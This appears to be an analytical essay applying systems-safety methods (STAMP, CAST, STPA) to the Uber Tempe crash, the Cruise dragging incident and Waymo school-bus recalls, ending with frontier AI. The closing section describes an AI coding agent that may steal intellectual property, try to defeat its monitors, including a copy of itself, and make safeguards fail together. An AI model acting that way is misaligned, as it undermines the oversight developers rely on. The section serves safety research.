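In a case like Tempe, the development loops would probably be more useful to analyze than the layers. An analyst studying the loops would ask who chose the training examples, whether any showed people pushing bicycles, and whether anyone counted how often labels changed. These questions treat the classifier's error as something people at ATG could have controlled. The NTSB reports that ATG regularly reviewed video from the car's eleven outward-facing cameras to develop the ADS, so it had a working feedback loop for its software, but it seldom watched the video of its operators. It is unknown whether the software loop ever picked up the unstable labels. A layer-by-layer analysis would require access to the network, and the NTSB published nothing that detailed.

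Combining the two kinds of analysis matters more when a car has no separate classifier or tracker. *UniSTPA* (2025) deals with end-to-end driving, in which one learned system handles most of the processing between the sensors and the controls. Ordinary STPA treats such a system as a black box, which hides the interactions between its internal modules. UniSTPA extends the analysis to those modules and to the data and training behind them. Engineers working on such a car might find no distinct tracking reset to remove, so they would depend even more on safeguards outside the model.

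Kroll and colleagues warn that the more detailed a STAMP analysis is, the greater the risk that people will treat passing it as proof of safety. They also leave open whether STAMP needs changes for AI systems, whose behaviour developers often specify through examples instead of written instructions.

Before the crash, ATG could have produced an analysis that looked complete. The analysis could have listed late recognition as a hazard, the operator as the control, inattention as a way for that control to fail, and the phone ban and in-car camera as the remedies. Each of these existed, so a reviewer who read only the document might have approved it. The reviewer would have had to ask for the video to discover that the remedies were not working.

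## Who was held responsible, and does a systems explanation excuse anyone?

Prosecutors charged only the operator over Herzberg's death. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence and received probation. If the control-structure explanation is right, Uber had the most power to prevent the crash. The company paid Herzberg's family, but prosecutors declined to charge it, and no trial examined how it ran its tests.

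### The probable cause and its ranking

The NTSB arranged the causes in three tiers. The first was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS "because she was visually distracted throughout the trip by her personal cell ...". The second tier, contributing factors, included ATG's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency. The third tier, "further factors", included Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight.

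This order does not reflect the balance of the Board's 19 formal findings, of which 11 concern ATG or its software and two concern the operator. The probable-cause statement also omits the software's wrong predictions, the braking rules and the disabled Volvo system, although the Board criticised ATG for each in separate findings.

The term "probable cause" is also easy to misread. Congress requires the NTSB to determine the probable causes of accidents, but in criminal law the same words mean enough evidence to charge somebody. The term doesn't literally mean the largest cause either, though people take it that way. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023), an Associated Press story, reported that the Board had found that the operator's failure was "the main cause of the crash".

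STAMP does not rank the factors in an accident. Leveson argues that the most effective accident models go "beyond assigning blame" and help engineers learn about all the factors involved. O'Reilly's *Balancing Accountability and Learning*, a chapter from a book on human error, describes those factors as "each necessary and only jointly sufficient", so the causal evidence alone cannot rank one above the others.

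A STAMP analyst would also treat the operator's inattention as something to explain. The Board partly explained it, finding that ATG's safety culture created conditions that contributed to her "extended distraction". By the Board's account, then, a contributing factor helped produce the probable cause. Green calls the Board's choice of probable cause inexplicable, and according to an overview on his website, Visual Expert, the conclusion directly contradicts the analysis. The claim of contradiction goes too far, because ATG could have made distraction likely and the distraction could still have led to the crash. But the Board gives no rule for ranking the operator's failure first.

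The operator could be singled out because she had the last chance to prevent the crash, or because she most clearly broke an instruction. Either rule might help a court decide whom to blame, but the NTSB does not assign blame, and it addressed its recommendations to organisations. In STAMP's terms, it might instead have stated that ATG tested software that it expected to make errors, without an effective way to stop the car when the software erred. The operator's inattention would then have been one reason ATG lacked an effective way to stop the car.

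The Board did disclose the other causes. Chemical Processing's *Get To The Root Of Accidents* warns that investigators sometimes identify causes but leave them out of their reports, often because of organisational politics. The Tempe report includes all the company's failures, though they come after the first sentence of the probable cause.

### Did the Board members disagree?

Vice chairman Bruce Landsberg's concurring statement, attached to the report, does not dispute the probable cause. Landsberg objects to the word "accident" because he considers the crash "predictable and avoidable". He criticises the operator, Herzberg, ATG and NHTSA, and defends including Herzberg by arguing that everyone has some responsibility for their own safety.

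Landsberg's most original point is that automation complacency, which the Board's findings attribute only to operators, also affected ATG's managers. In his view, they removed the second person from the car because testing was going so well, and then did not check whether operators obeyed the phone rule. The evidence for this is mixed, because removing the second person also let ATG run more test cars, which suggests a wish for more miles at least as much as misplaced trust.

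The Board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, put more emphasis on the company. According to Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022), he told a public meeting of the Board that the collision was "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that did not make safety its top priority. Sumwalt used the language of a chain-of-events model, but to direct attention away from the last event. He and Landsberg both signed the report that put the operator first among the causes.

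### The settlement and the decision not to charge Uber

Ten days after the crash, Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and her daughter, Christine Wood. Wood told Wired that the sum was in the low millions of dollars. Months later, Uber also settled with Herzberg's parents and son. Ryan et al. report that Uber preferred to say it had "resolved" the civil case and did not admit liability. They consider the settlement a missed opportunity to test who is liable in civil law when an AI-based system contributes to a death. But a long test case might have done more for the law than for Wood, who had been homeless and used the money to help buy a house.

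Wood also sued Arizona for negligence. The state responded that Uber was "vicariously liable", meaning legally answerable for its employee's conduct. The case was dismissed, so no court decided how much responsibility the state or Uber bore.

The prosecutor for Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a conflict of interest from previous work with Uber, so the office passed the criminal case to neighbouring Yavapai County. Sheila Polk, the Yavapai County Attorney, returned the case on 4 March 2019 with a one-page letter, in which she wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). The law firm Jones Day (2019) noted that Polk did not explain why.

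Polk believed that the collision video probably did not show events accurately, and recommended that an expert determine what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen". Her decision about Uber had removed the conflict of interest, so she sent the case back to Maricopa County to consider other charges.

Different offices therefore made the decisions about the company and the operator, 17 months apart. Polk's decision came eight months before the NTSB published its findings on ATG's braking rules and supervision of operators. The letter does not show whether her office knew about these problems. It discusses only the corporation, not individual managers.

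### The case against the operator

In August 2020, a Maricopa County grand jury indicted the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, for negligent homicide. She pleaded not guilty, and the court released her with an ankle monitor, according to KJZZ's *Negligent Homicide Charges Filed In Tempe Self-Driving Uber Death* (2020). She faced four to eight years in prison if convicted.

In *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause*, Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, asked the court to send the case back to the grand jury. They argued that jurors had not heard about the disabled Volvo system, the removal of the second operator or the NTSB's finding on complacency. They also wrote that she did not know that Volvo's braking was off or that Uber's software would delay its own braking. If that is true, ATG had given her a false impression of how much protection she had.

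The motion sometimes overstates its case. For example, it claims that her conduct "barely cracked" the NTSB's top ten concerns because it appears ninth and tenth in the list of findings. But the findings are not ranked, since the first one covers things that played no part in the crash.

The lawyers' argument about the standard of care is stronger. Negligent homicide in Arizona requires a "gross deviation" from how a reasonable person would behave in the same situation. The lawyers argue in their motion that prosecutors let jurors compare Vasquez to the driver of an ordinary car, when they should have compared her to someone supervising an automated one. The difference matters because, in experiments, supervisors generally react more slowly than drivers.

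Inattention can be a typical result of automation and still be a gross deviation, although the lawyers argue that this is impossible by definition. Many people break speed limits, but that does not make every speed reasonable. The research shows that supervisors' attention fades, but it does not show that a reasonable supervisor would spend a third of the trip looking down.

Other operators' experiences support both sides. Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, told Wired that he took a photo at a red light on his first day alone and reported himself. Video showed that he had kept typing after the car started moving, which he did not remember. Flavio Beltran lost his job in Tempe for photographing a plane's contrail. Both men said they would not have done it with a second person in the car. But Beltran rejected any comparison with Vasquez, whose behaviour he considered far worse.

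### Which phone was it?

The most important factual dispute was about her phones. In *Demand For Dismissal*, a letter to prosecutors, Kratter and Morrison (2022) defended her claim that she had only been listening to the television show while she followed work messages on Slack. They wrote that her personal phone, in a gold case, was streaming the show from the passenger seat, and that the phone near her knee was her work phone, in a black case.

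Some of the evidence supports the operator's lawyers. In their own data extraction, police found the streaming app only on the gold phone, and the lawyers say the video shows her putting the black one near her knee. If they are right, the NTSB identified the wrong phone in its probable cause. ATG would also have been giving operators contradictory instructions, since it forbade them to use a phone while driving but required them to monitor messages on one.

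But Vasquez had originally told NTSB investigators that she was looking at the ADS's tablet. Slack was on both phones. Her lawyers believed that the police software could not recover Slack messages, so there was apparently no record of her reading any. A detective testified that she had looked towards her knee at least 166 times and sometimes smiled or laughed. Prosecutors replied that the defence could present its "alternative account" at trial.

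Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment on 28 July 2023 instead of going to trial. Unlike negligent homicide, endangerment does not require proof that the defendant caused a death. Judge David Garbarino sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, and her offence could become a misdemeanour if she completed it.

According to Newsday, Morrison argued at the hearing that Uber should share the blame because it had put Vasquez in the car alone, making a crash "not a question of if but when". He asked for six months of unsupervised probation. Prosecutor Tiffany Brady replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Both could be right, since a company can assign a job that people are likely to do badly, and the person who accepts it can still do it much worse than they could have.

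### Was she a moral crumple zone?

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses this as a metaphor for the nearest human operator, who had limited control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails, which protects the technology.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and early news coverage blamed human error. But no gauge in the control room showed the cooling-water level directly. The operators inferred it from the level in another tank, which was misleading because that tank stayed full. Another is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Elish argues that the pilots had enough information to react, but that years of highly automated flying had left them poorly prepared to use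 it.

Elish also discusses the Tempe crash, using the NTSB's preliminary report. She questions whether ATG should have given anyone the job of taking over at the last moment, and notes that media coverage quickly turned to the operator. Within days of the crash, Tempe's police chief said that Uber "would likely not be at fault", but did not rule out charging the operator.

The concept fits the outcome of the criminal case well, because the operator was the only person charged. It also fits much of her working situation, since ATG had removed her colleague, seldom checked on her and gave her no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact.

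It fits her degree of control less well. She could see the road through the windscreen, so unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she did not have to rely on a misleading instrument. She could also override the software by touching the brake or the wheel. She knew watching the road was her main duty, and she had seconds to act. Her lawyers calculated that an attentive person would have had only 1.8 seconds to notice Herzberg and react, but that figure, like the NTSB's similar one, is probably too low. Tempe police went to the other extreme and called the crash "entirely avoidable".

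Blaming her also did not protect the technology's reputation. Governor Ducey suspended Uber's testing in Arizona, the company laid off its nearly 300 test employees in Tempe, and the NTSB documented the software's faults in detail. Her prosecution may have protected the company's legal position, though Polk had cleared Uber well before the indictment.

The timing of the indictment also raises a problem for part of Elish's account. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation-therapy machine whose software caused massive overdoses in the 1980s. The press blamed the machine instead of its operators, and Elish suggests this was partly because the accidents became public only after investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. In Tempe, prosecutors had the NTSB's full report for nine months before the indictment and still charged only the operator. More time and better information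 evidently do not always shift blame away from the operator.

Elish's concept describes a misattribution of responsibility, but much of the responsibility in this case was correctly assigned to Vasquez. The concept therefore explains why she was the only person prosecuted better than it explains why she was prosecuted at all. The unfairness is more that no one from ATG was prosecuted with her.

### Mapping the kinds of responsibility

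People often use "responsible" in several senses at once. Ryan et al., engineers, philosophers and lawyers at the University of York, separate four of them:

- *Role responsibility* covers the tasks and duties that come with a position.
- *Causal responsibility* means having helped to bring something about.
- *Legal responsibility* means being liable to punishment, compensation or a court order.
- *Moral responsibility* means deserving praise or blame.

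They express each claim in the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", where an occurrence is a decision, an action or an omission. Their diagrams link actors to occurrences with arrows labelled by the kind of responsibility. The first diagram of the Tempe case shows who had which task before the crash. In the second, they add words such as "late" or "insufficient" to the tasks that went wrong and change the labels on the arrows. For example, the ADS's role of warning the operator becomes a causal responsibility for a late warning. The ADS has only causal responsibility for the late warning because software is not a legal person or a moral agent.

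They also list each party's legal position. The table below gives the entries for the seven factors they consider contributing causes.

| What went wrong | Whose role | Legal duty identified | Legal outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention to the road | Operator | Yes | Guilty plea |
| Little monitoring of operators | ATG | None | Not tested |
| Poor risk analysis | ATG | None known | Not tested |
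| Volvo's automatic braking switched off | ATG | None known | Not tested |
| Weak safety culture | ATG | None known | Not tested |
| Weak state and federal oversight | Regulators and lawmakers | Not available | None |
| Crossing the road illegally | Herzberg | Yes | None |

The operator's conviction matches the third column more closely than any measure of each party's contribution. She had a clear legal duty, whereas ATG mainly had good practice to follow. Polk may have cleared Uber for this reason, although she does not say so in her letter. The regulators appear above ATG in the diagram, even though ATG's safety assessment was voluntary.

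The moral labels are more debatable. Ryan et al. hold the operator morally accountable for insufficient monitoring and ATG morally responsible for its safety culture. But they assign ATG only causal responsibility for its poor risk analysis, because staff were under pressure to deliver and felt unable to raise concerns, so the failure may not have been voluntary. That could excuse a junior engineer, but it is a weak excuse for ATG as an institution, since much of the pressure came from the company's own leaders. Ryan et al. treat ATG as a single actor because public documents do not attribute its decisions to individuals, and this hides the difference between those who applied the pressure and those who felt it.

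They acknowledge that such judgements may be highly subjective. Their method is more useful for finding gaps before an accident. An analyst who drew the first diagram in 2017 and asked which tasks were missing or overloaded would have had good reason to question the use of a single operator.

### Explaining an accident and assigning blame

A systems explanation shows how a crash became possible and what would make another less likely. Whether a person is to blame depends on what they had a duty to do, what they knew, and whether they could have acted differently, as well as whether they contributed to the crash. ATG's failures therefore do not excuse Vasquez if she chose to watch a show, though they may be a reason for a lighter sentence.

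One person's blame does not reduce another's. If a manager knew that operators were using phones and did not check the video, the operator is no less at fault. A control structure can widen accountability by helping to identify managers and officials whom an investigator working backwards from the impact might never reach.

A systems explanation risks widening accountability so far that nobody has to answer for anything. Ryan et al. call this the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who is responsible. In Tempe, many people at ATG and in government contributed to the outcome, while the operator was a single person recorded on video.

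Punishment can also make a system less safe if it discourages people from reporting mistakes. Caplinger reported his own phone use, and ATG fired him to set an example. ATG had to enforce its phone rule somehow, but any operator who heard about the firing had a good reason to keep quiet about the next lapse. This mattered because ATG relied heavily on operators to report problems.

Giving managers specific duties in advance is one way to hold them to account without spreading blame over everyone. Ryan et al. point to Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which covers members of the public whom an organisation's work may affect and provides criminal penalties for organisational failures. Risk assessment is central to compliance. Under a similar law in Arizona, prosecutors could have asked whether ATG had properly assessed the risk of using lone operators, whatever they decided about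 the operator herself.

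## Does the lesson hold when no one is at the wheel?

In Tempe, ATG relied on a person in the driver's seat to catch the software's errors. Robotaxis carry passengers with nobody in that seat, so an inattentive operator cannot help explain their failures, though the rest of the control structure still can. In San Francisco in 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise hit a woman and dragged her along the road. From 2025, cars run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, repeatedly passed school buses that had stopped for children, even after a software repair. In both cases, as at ATG, a rule engineers wrote to avoid one problem created another danger.

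### The Cruise crash

The main record of the San Francisco crash is a filing that Cruise (2024) made to California's utilities regulator. It contains two reports that Cruise commissioned, one on the company's conduct by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the events from these documents and judged the car and the company more harshly than the two firms had.

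At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When the light changed, both accelerated towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction, where a woman was crossing against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking, throwing her into the path of the Cruise car, and then fled.

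The table gives times in seconds before (−) or after (+) the Cruise car hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.7 | The ADS predicts that she will cross its lane, and the car keeps accelerating |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the ADS considers only conflicts with its own path |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph; the Cruise car is doing about 18 mph |
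| −2.0 | The ADS begins to lose track of her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.25 | The ADS commands braking and steering |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the ADS registers a side impact |
| +1.78 | The car stops, with her underneath |
| +1.83 | The car starts to pull over |
| +8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on |

Exponent wrote that the car might have hit her even if the ADS had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed, would have avoided contact. A car that reacted to the earlier collision would have had up to 2.9 seconds. Exponent is more convincing in saying that a human driver would probably not have stopped in time, since people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. But Koopman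 objects that the analysis switches between comparing the car with a fast, capable robot and with an ordinary driver.

The dragging is easier to explain. After a collision, Cruise's software selected either an emergency stop or a less drastic response, partly by estimating which side of the car had been hit. Just before the impact, the lidars used for this estimate detected only the woman's raised leg. The software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it, registered a side impact and directed the car to pull over into the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but because of a map error, the software did not register this. The car might have dragged her up to 100 feet, and it stopped earlier only because one wheel was turning at a different rate from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

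In Tempe, the changing labels mattered because the software discarded an object's tracking history with each change. Cruise had reduced its software's dependence on labels by having it treat anything other than a vehicle as a person after a collision. Exponent therefore concluded that the unstable classification of the woman did not contribute to the dragging, although the software still needed to locate her.

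A correct estimate of her position would have triggered an emergency stop, and a correct map would probably have kept the car still too. Each of these repairs would have fixed one component, whereas Koopman's proposal covers both errors and others that nobody has found yet. Under his proposal, the car should not move after a collision until it is clear where every vulnerable person nearby is, including anyone underneath it. Cruise said its own remedy, a software update, would have kept the car stationary in this crash.

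### What Cruise told regulators

Some of Cruise's remote-assistance contractors in Arizona saw or heard the collision within seconds. News of the dragging first spread widely among Cruise's own employees at 3:45 the next morning, when an engineer posted it in the company's chat. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging by the time Cruise met regulators later that day, and it appears in notes from a preparatory meeting as "the biggest issue".

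Cruise's representatives did not mention the dragging to NHTSA or to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which had issued Cruise's driverless permit. According to Quinn Emanuel, the representatives played or tried to play a 45-second video that showed the dragging, and expected officials to ask questions. Internet problems probably kept the officials from seeing the video clearly. Journalists got a shorter video that ended before the dragging.

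On 24 October, the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit and said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere and recalled 950 vehicles. Its chief executive resigned, and the company cut 24 per cent of its workforce. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) cites a news report that Cruise paid the woman more than $8 million.

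Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence so far did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. It blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. One meeting with San Francisco's transport, police and fire departments supports this reading, because the video played properly there, officials noticed the dragging and Cruise discussed it with them. But the law firm interviewed no regulators, and a bad connection cannot explain why Cruise also left the dragging out of its first two written reports to NHTSA. Koopman points out that two senior employees had approved a draft narrative that didn't mention the dragging.

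### Who could have stopped the car?

The two crashes had different gaps in their control structures.

| | Uber in Tempe | Cruise in San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Person able to stop the car at once | Operator in the driver's seat | Nobody |
| Automatic protection that did not act | Volvo's AEB, switched off | Emergency stop after a collision, not selected |
| Rule that added to the danger | Wait a second, and do not brake hard just to soften a crash | Pull over after a collision judged less severe |
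| Purpose of the rule | Avoid braking for false alarms | Get the car out of traffic |
| Information the company did not use in time | Video of operators | What its remote contractors had seen and heard |
| What regulators relied on | A person in the car | Permits and the company's own account |

The operator in Tempe could brake but was not watching. Cruise's car stood still for a twentieth of a second, then moved again without waiting for advice from its remote staff. They were watching within about five seconds, but the car was already moving by then. In STAMP terms, they had feedback but no control action they could use in time.

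Koopman suggests that Cruise designed the car to move off quickly because its robotaxis had drawn heavy criticism for stopping and blocking traffic. If so, Cruise's engineers had a real problem to solve, as ATG's did with false alarms, because a stopped car can block an ambulance. But they could have limited the rule to cases where the car had not hit anything that might be a person, or made the car wait briefly for a remote worker.

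Koopman also argues that Cruise removed its on-board safety supervisors too early, and that one could have prevented the dragging and perhaps the first impact. Tempe is a reason to doubt that a supervisor would have prevented the first impact, because a supervisor may be looking elsewhere when danger develops. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that one would have prevented the dragging, because even a person absorbed in a phone would probably have felt the car run over somebody.

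Remote staff could still have helped after the car stopped, but Koopman found no sign that Cruise or its contractors called the emergency services; a bystander did. The contractors described the crash to Cruise as a minor collision, and Cruise did not interview them until eight days later. The company had a plan for serious incidents, but at least one employee said that staff abandoned it because it required too much manual work.

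Waymo's response to a later collision in Santa Monica, California, shows that this part of the structure can work. One of its cars braked from 17 mph and hit a student, who had minor injuries and walked to the kerb. According to the NTSB, the car stopped almost immediately and stayed in its lane. A remote agent called 911 and only later directed the car to the side of the road. This was the right order, though the case was easier than Cruise's because the student was not trapped under the car.

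### Waymo and the school buses

In Texas, drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights and stay stopped until it finishes loading. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove past it. Waymo explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form manufacturers use to describe a defect.

Waymo had programmed its cars not to get in the way of "priority vehicles", which included public buses and school buses. This feature had caused no such trouble until a software release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the ADS predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, the ADS could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car would drive on to get out of its way.

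This case resembles Leveson's chemical reactor more closely than Tempe does. The rule about priority vehicles was sensible, and the new prediction method may have been better overall, but together they made the car break a more important rule. Testing each part separately could easily have missed the problem. A company that keeps improving its components therefore also has to keep checking how they interact.

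Waymo detected the first known case through its own monitoring on 22 September. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October, and on 30 October Waymo decided to send out a software fix without waiting for its next regular release. All 3,067 affected vehicles had it by 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus. Waymo filed the recall in December, by which time it knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

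### What the repair achieved

Waymo's cars kept passing school buses after the repair. The repair could not have prevented one incident, on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus with its stop arms out. The car then sent a remote agent in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus was loading.

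The software at first handled its uncertainty correctly, by stopping and querying an agent. But the car then acted on a single wrong answer even though the bus's stop arms were still out. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent got it wrong. One possible safeguard would be to require a second agent to confirm any instruction to pass what might be a school bus, since waiting a little longer would do little harm.

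Remote assistance therefore keeps the human weakness in the Tempe structure but changes the kind of mistake that matters. ATG's operator had to notice a danger within seconds and without being asked, while Waymo's agent had to answer a specific question about a car that had already stopped. The second job is much easier to do well, and a company can test agents by sending them questions with known answers. School Bus Fleet reported that a Senate investigation has since raised concerns about how companies use remote operators.

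The NTSB added another Austin case, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal review of whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency said most of the incidents had happened after November 2025, when Waymo reported the repair was complete (Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026)).

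Koopman concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall failed to fully address the problem. Koopman is right about the hazard, though the repair may still have fixed the particular fault that Waymo described. The January case had a different cause, and NHTSA is still investigating what caused the others. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. That is encouraging but not conclusive, because schools close for much of the summer and not every illegal pass leads to a citation.

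Regulators were better informed here than in either earlier case. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its stop arms, and Austin's school district reported violations to the authorities. Officials therefore did not have to rely on the company's account, whereas the DMV largely did with Cruise. Arizona had no comparable source of information about ATG's operators.

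Waymo has also dealt with some weaknesses by changing its operations before a software fix is ready. It did this as an interim remedy in a 2026 recall of up to 3,791 vehicles over flooded roads, according to NHTSA. A June recall covered up to 3,871 vehicles that might enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. NHTSA (2026) noted in its acknowledgment of that recall that Waymo had changed the scope of its operations while it developed a repair. Like a lower speed in Tempe, limiting where a car may drive can protect people from an error that engineers have not yet fixed.

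### How far can better components go?

Waymo's strongest defence is that its cars may still be safer than people. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the company was confident it did better than human drivers around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026). The January incident gives this some support, because five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

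The published numbers are not enough to show whether Waymo's cars pass stopped school buses more often than human drivers do. Waymo's ADS was driving about two million miles a week in autumn 2025, according to NHTSA. The 12 citations cover about seven weeks, so there was roughly one for every 1.2 million miles. But most of those miles involved no stopped school bus. A fair comparison needs the share of stopped buses that Waymo's cars passed and the same share for human drivers. Waymo's safety board looked at human rates before deciding on the recall, but the recall report does not give them.

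Cruise's record shows how little a good average can prove about rare events. Its cars had driven more than five million miles before one injured a pedestrian, in the San Francisco crash. If such injuries occur at random, one in five million miles is compatible with a true rate anywhere between one in 0.9 million miles and one in 200 million (the 95 per cent interval for a single event). Cruise's chief executive nevertheless cited the overall driving record when the company decided to keep its fleet running after the crash.

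Better components help because they reduce how often the other safeguards are needed, but they also allow companies to drive more. A fleet that makes a particular error once every million miles will make it about twice a week if it drives two million miles a week. Because the cars share software, an update can give thousands of them the same fault within days. Shared software also let Waymo repair its whole fleet in under two weeks, which no campaign aimed at human drivers could do.

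A low crash rate can justify putting driverless cars on the road, but it does not show that the company will respond well when one of them makes a mistake. Cruise had the permits and the mileage, but its car moved before help arrived, and its managers did not tell regulators what had happened.

### From cars to frontier AI

Some researchers apply the same methods to AI systems other than automated vehicles. Kroll and colleagues extend their argument about component tests to much of current AI safety work, including benchmarks, filters and alignment (training a model to behave as its developers want).

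One of their examples is a model that American healthcare providers used to decide which patients needed extra care. It measured how ill patients were by the cost of their past treatment. Less was spent on Black patients for equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Predicting cost more accurately would not have helped, because the developers had chosen the wrong thing to predict.

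Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, works through an example with STPA, the forward-looking counterpart of CAST. ("Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models.) Researchers at an AI company use an AI agent to write code and run experiments, without knowing whether they can trust it. The loss to prevent is the theft of the company's intellectual property.

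The control structure mixes people and software, as ATG's did. It includes the researchers who give the agent tasks, a team that maintains the safeguards and can shut the agent down, and a human auditor who inspects suspicious work. Two other models check the agent's output, and a layer of ordinary software passes requests and results between them all. Mylius asks STPA's four questions about each control action, then looks for reasons it might become unsafe.

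Several of the reasons have parallels in the Tempe case. Security staff may lack the authority to insist on a shutdown when research managers want to finish a project, much as nobody at ATG had the specific job of questioning its testing plans. The company may also have no way to confirm that a safeguard has worked. Testing the model alone would not reveal these organisational and feedback problems.

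The study shows that engineers can apply STPA to such a system, but it does not yet show that doing so makes the system safer. Mylius analysed a published outline instead of a real company's arrangements, and followed only one of 18 hazards in detail. The outline was not meant to be exhaustive, so finding causes missing from it was a fairly easy test. The analysis also covers only the agent in use and not the testing beforehand, a gap similar to the one Qi and colleagues found in most STPA studies of learned components.

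Mylius acknowledges that other systematic methods might find the same causes, and recommends a trial inside an AI company that records both costs and results. The best practical evidence in the paper comes from Google, where two engineers spent five months part-time applying STPA to the reliability of its services. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The result is promising, but it comes from conventional software and relies on a judgement made after the incidents.

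This kind of analysis is also easier for cars than for general-purpose AI models. A robotaxi has a limited task, so engineers can list most of the things it must not do, and Waymo can keep its cars away from places they handle badly. People can ask a general-purpose model for almost anything, which makes both steps harder.

The losses also differ in how easily they are detected. A collision is usually obvious, and a bus camera can record an illegal pass, but someone who receives bad advice from a model, or whose data it leaks, may never find out. The control structure may then lack the feedback it needs.

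A car also has a stopping distance, so analysts can calculate how late ATG's operator could have braked and show that Cruise's remote staff connected too late. Software agents have no general equivalent. An agent might do harm in less time than a person takes to read an alert, or leave a flaw in a program that causes trouble months later. Analysts can still ask whether a human check would come in time, but often they cannot calculate the answer.

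The largest difference is that Uber's classifier, though unreliable, could not work around the operator. In Mylius's example, the company has to allow for an agent that may try to defeat its safeguards, and one of the models that checks the agent's work is another copy of it. ATG's safeguards failed together because one company had weakened them all. An agent of this kind might look for ways to make them fail together, so estimates of how often each one fails by chance would be much less useful for judging the risk.
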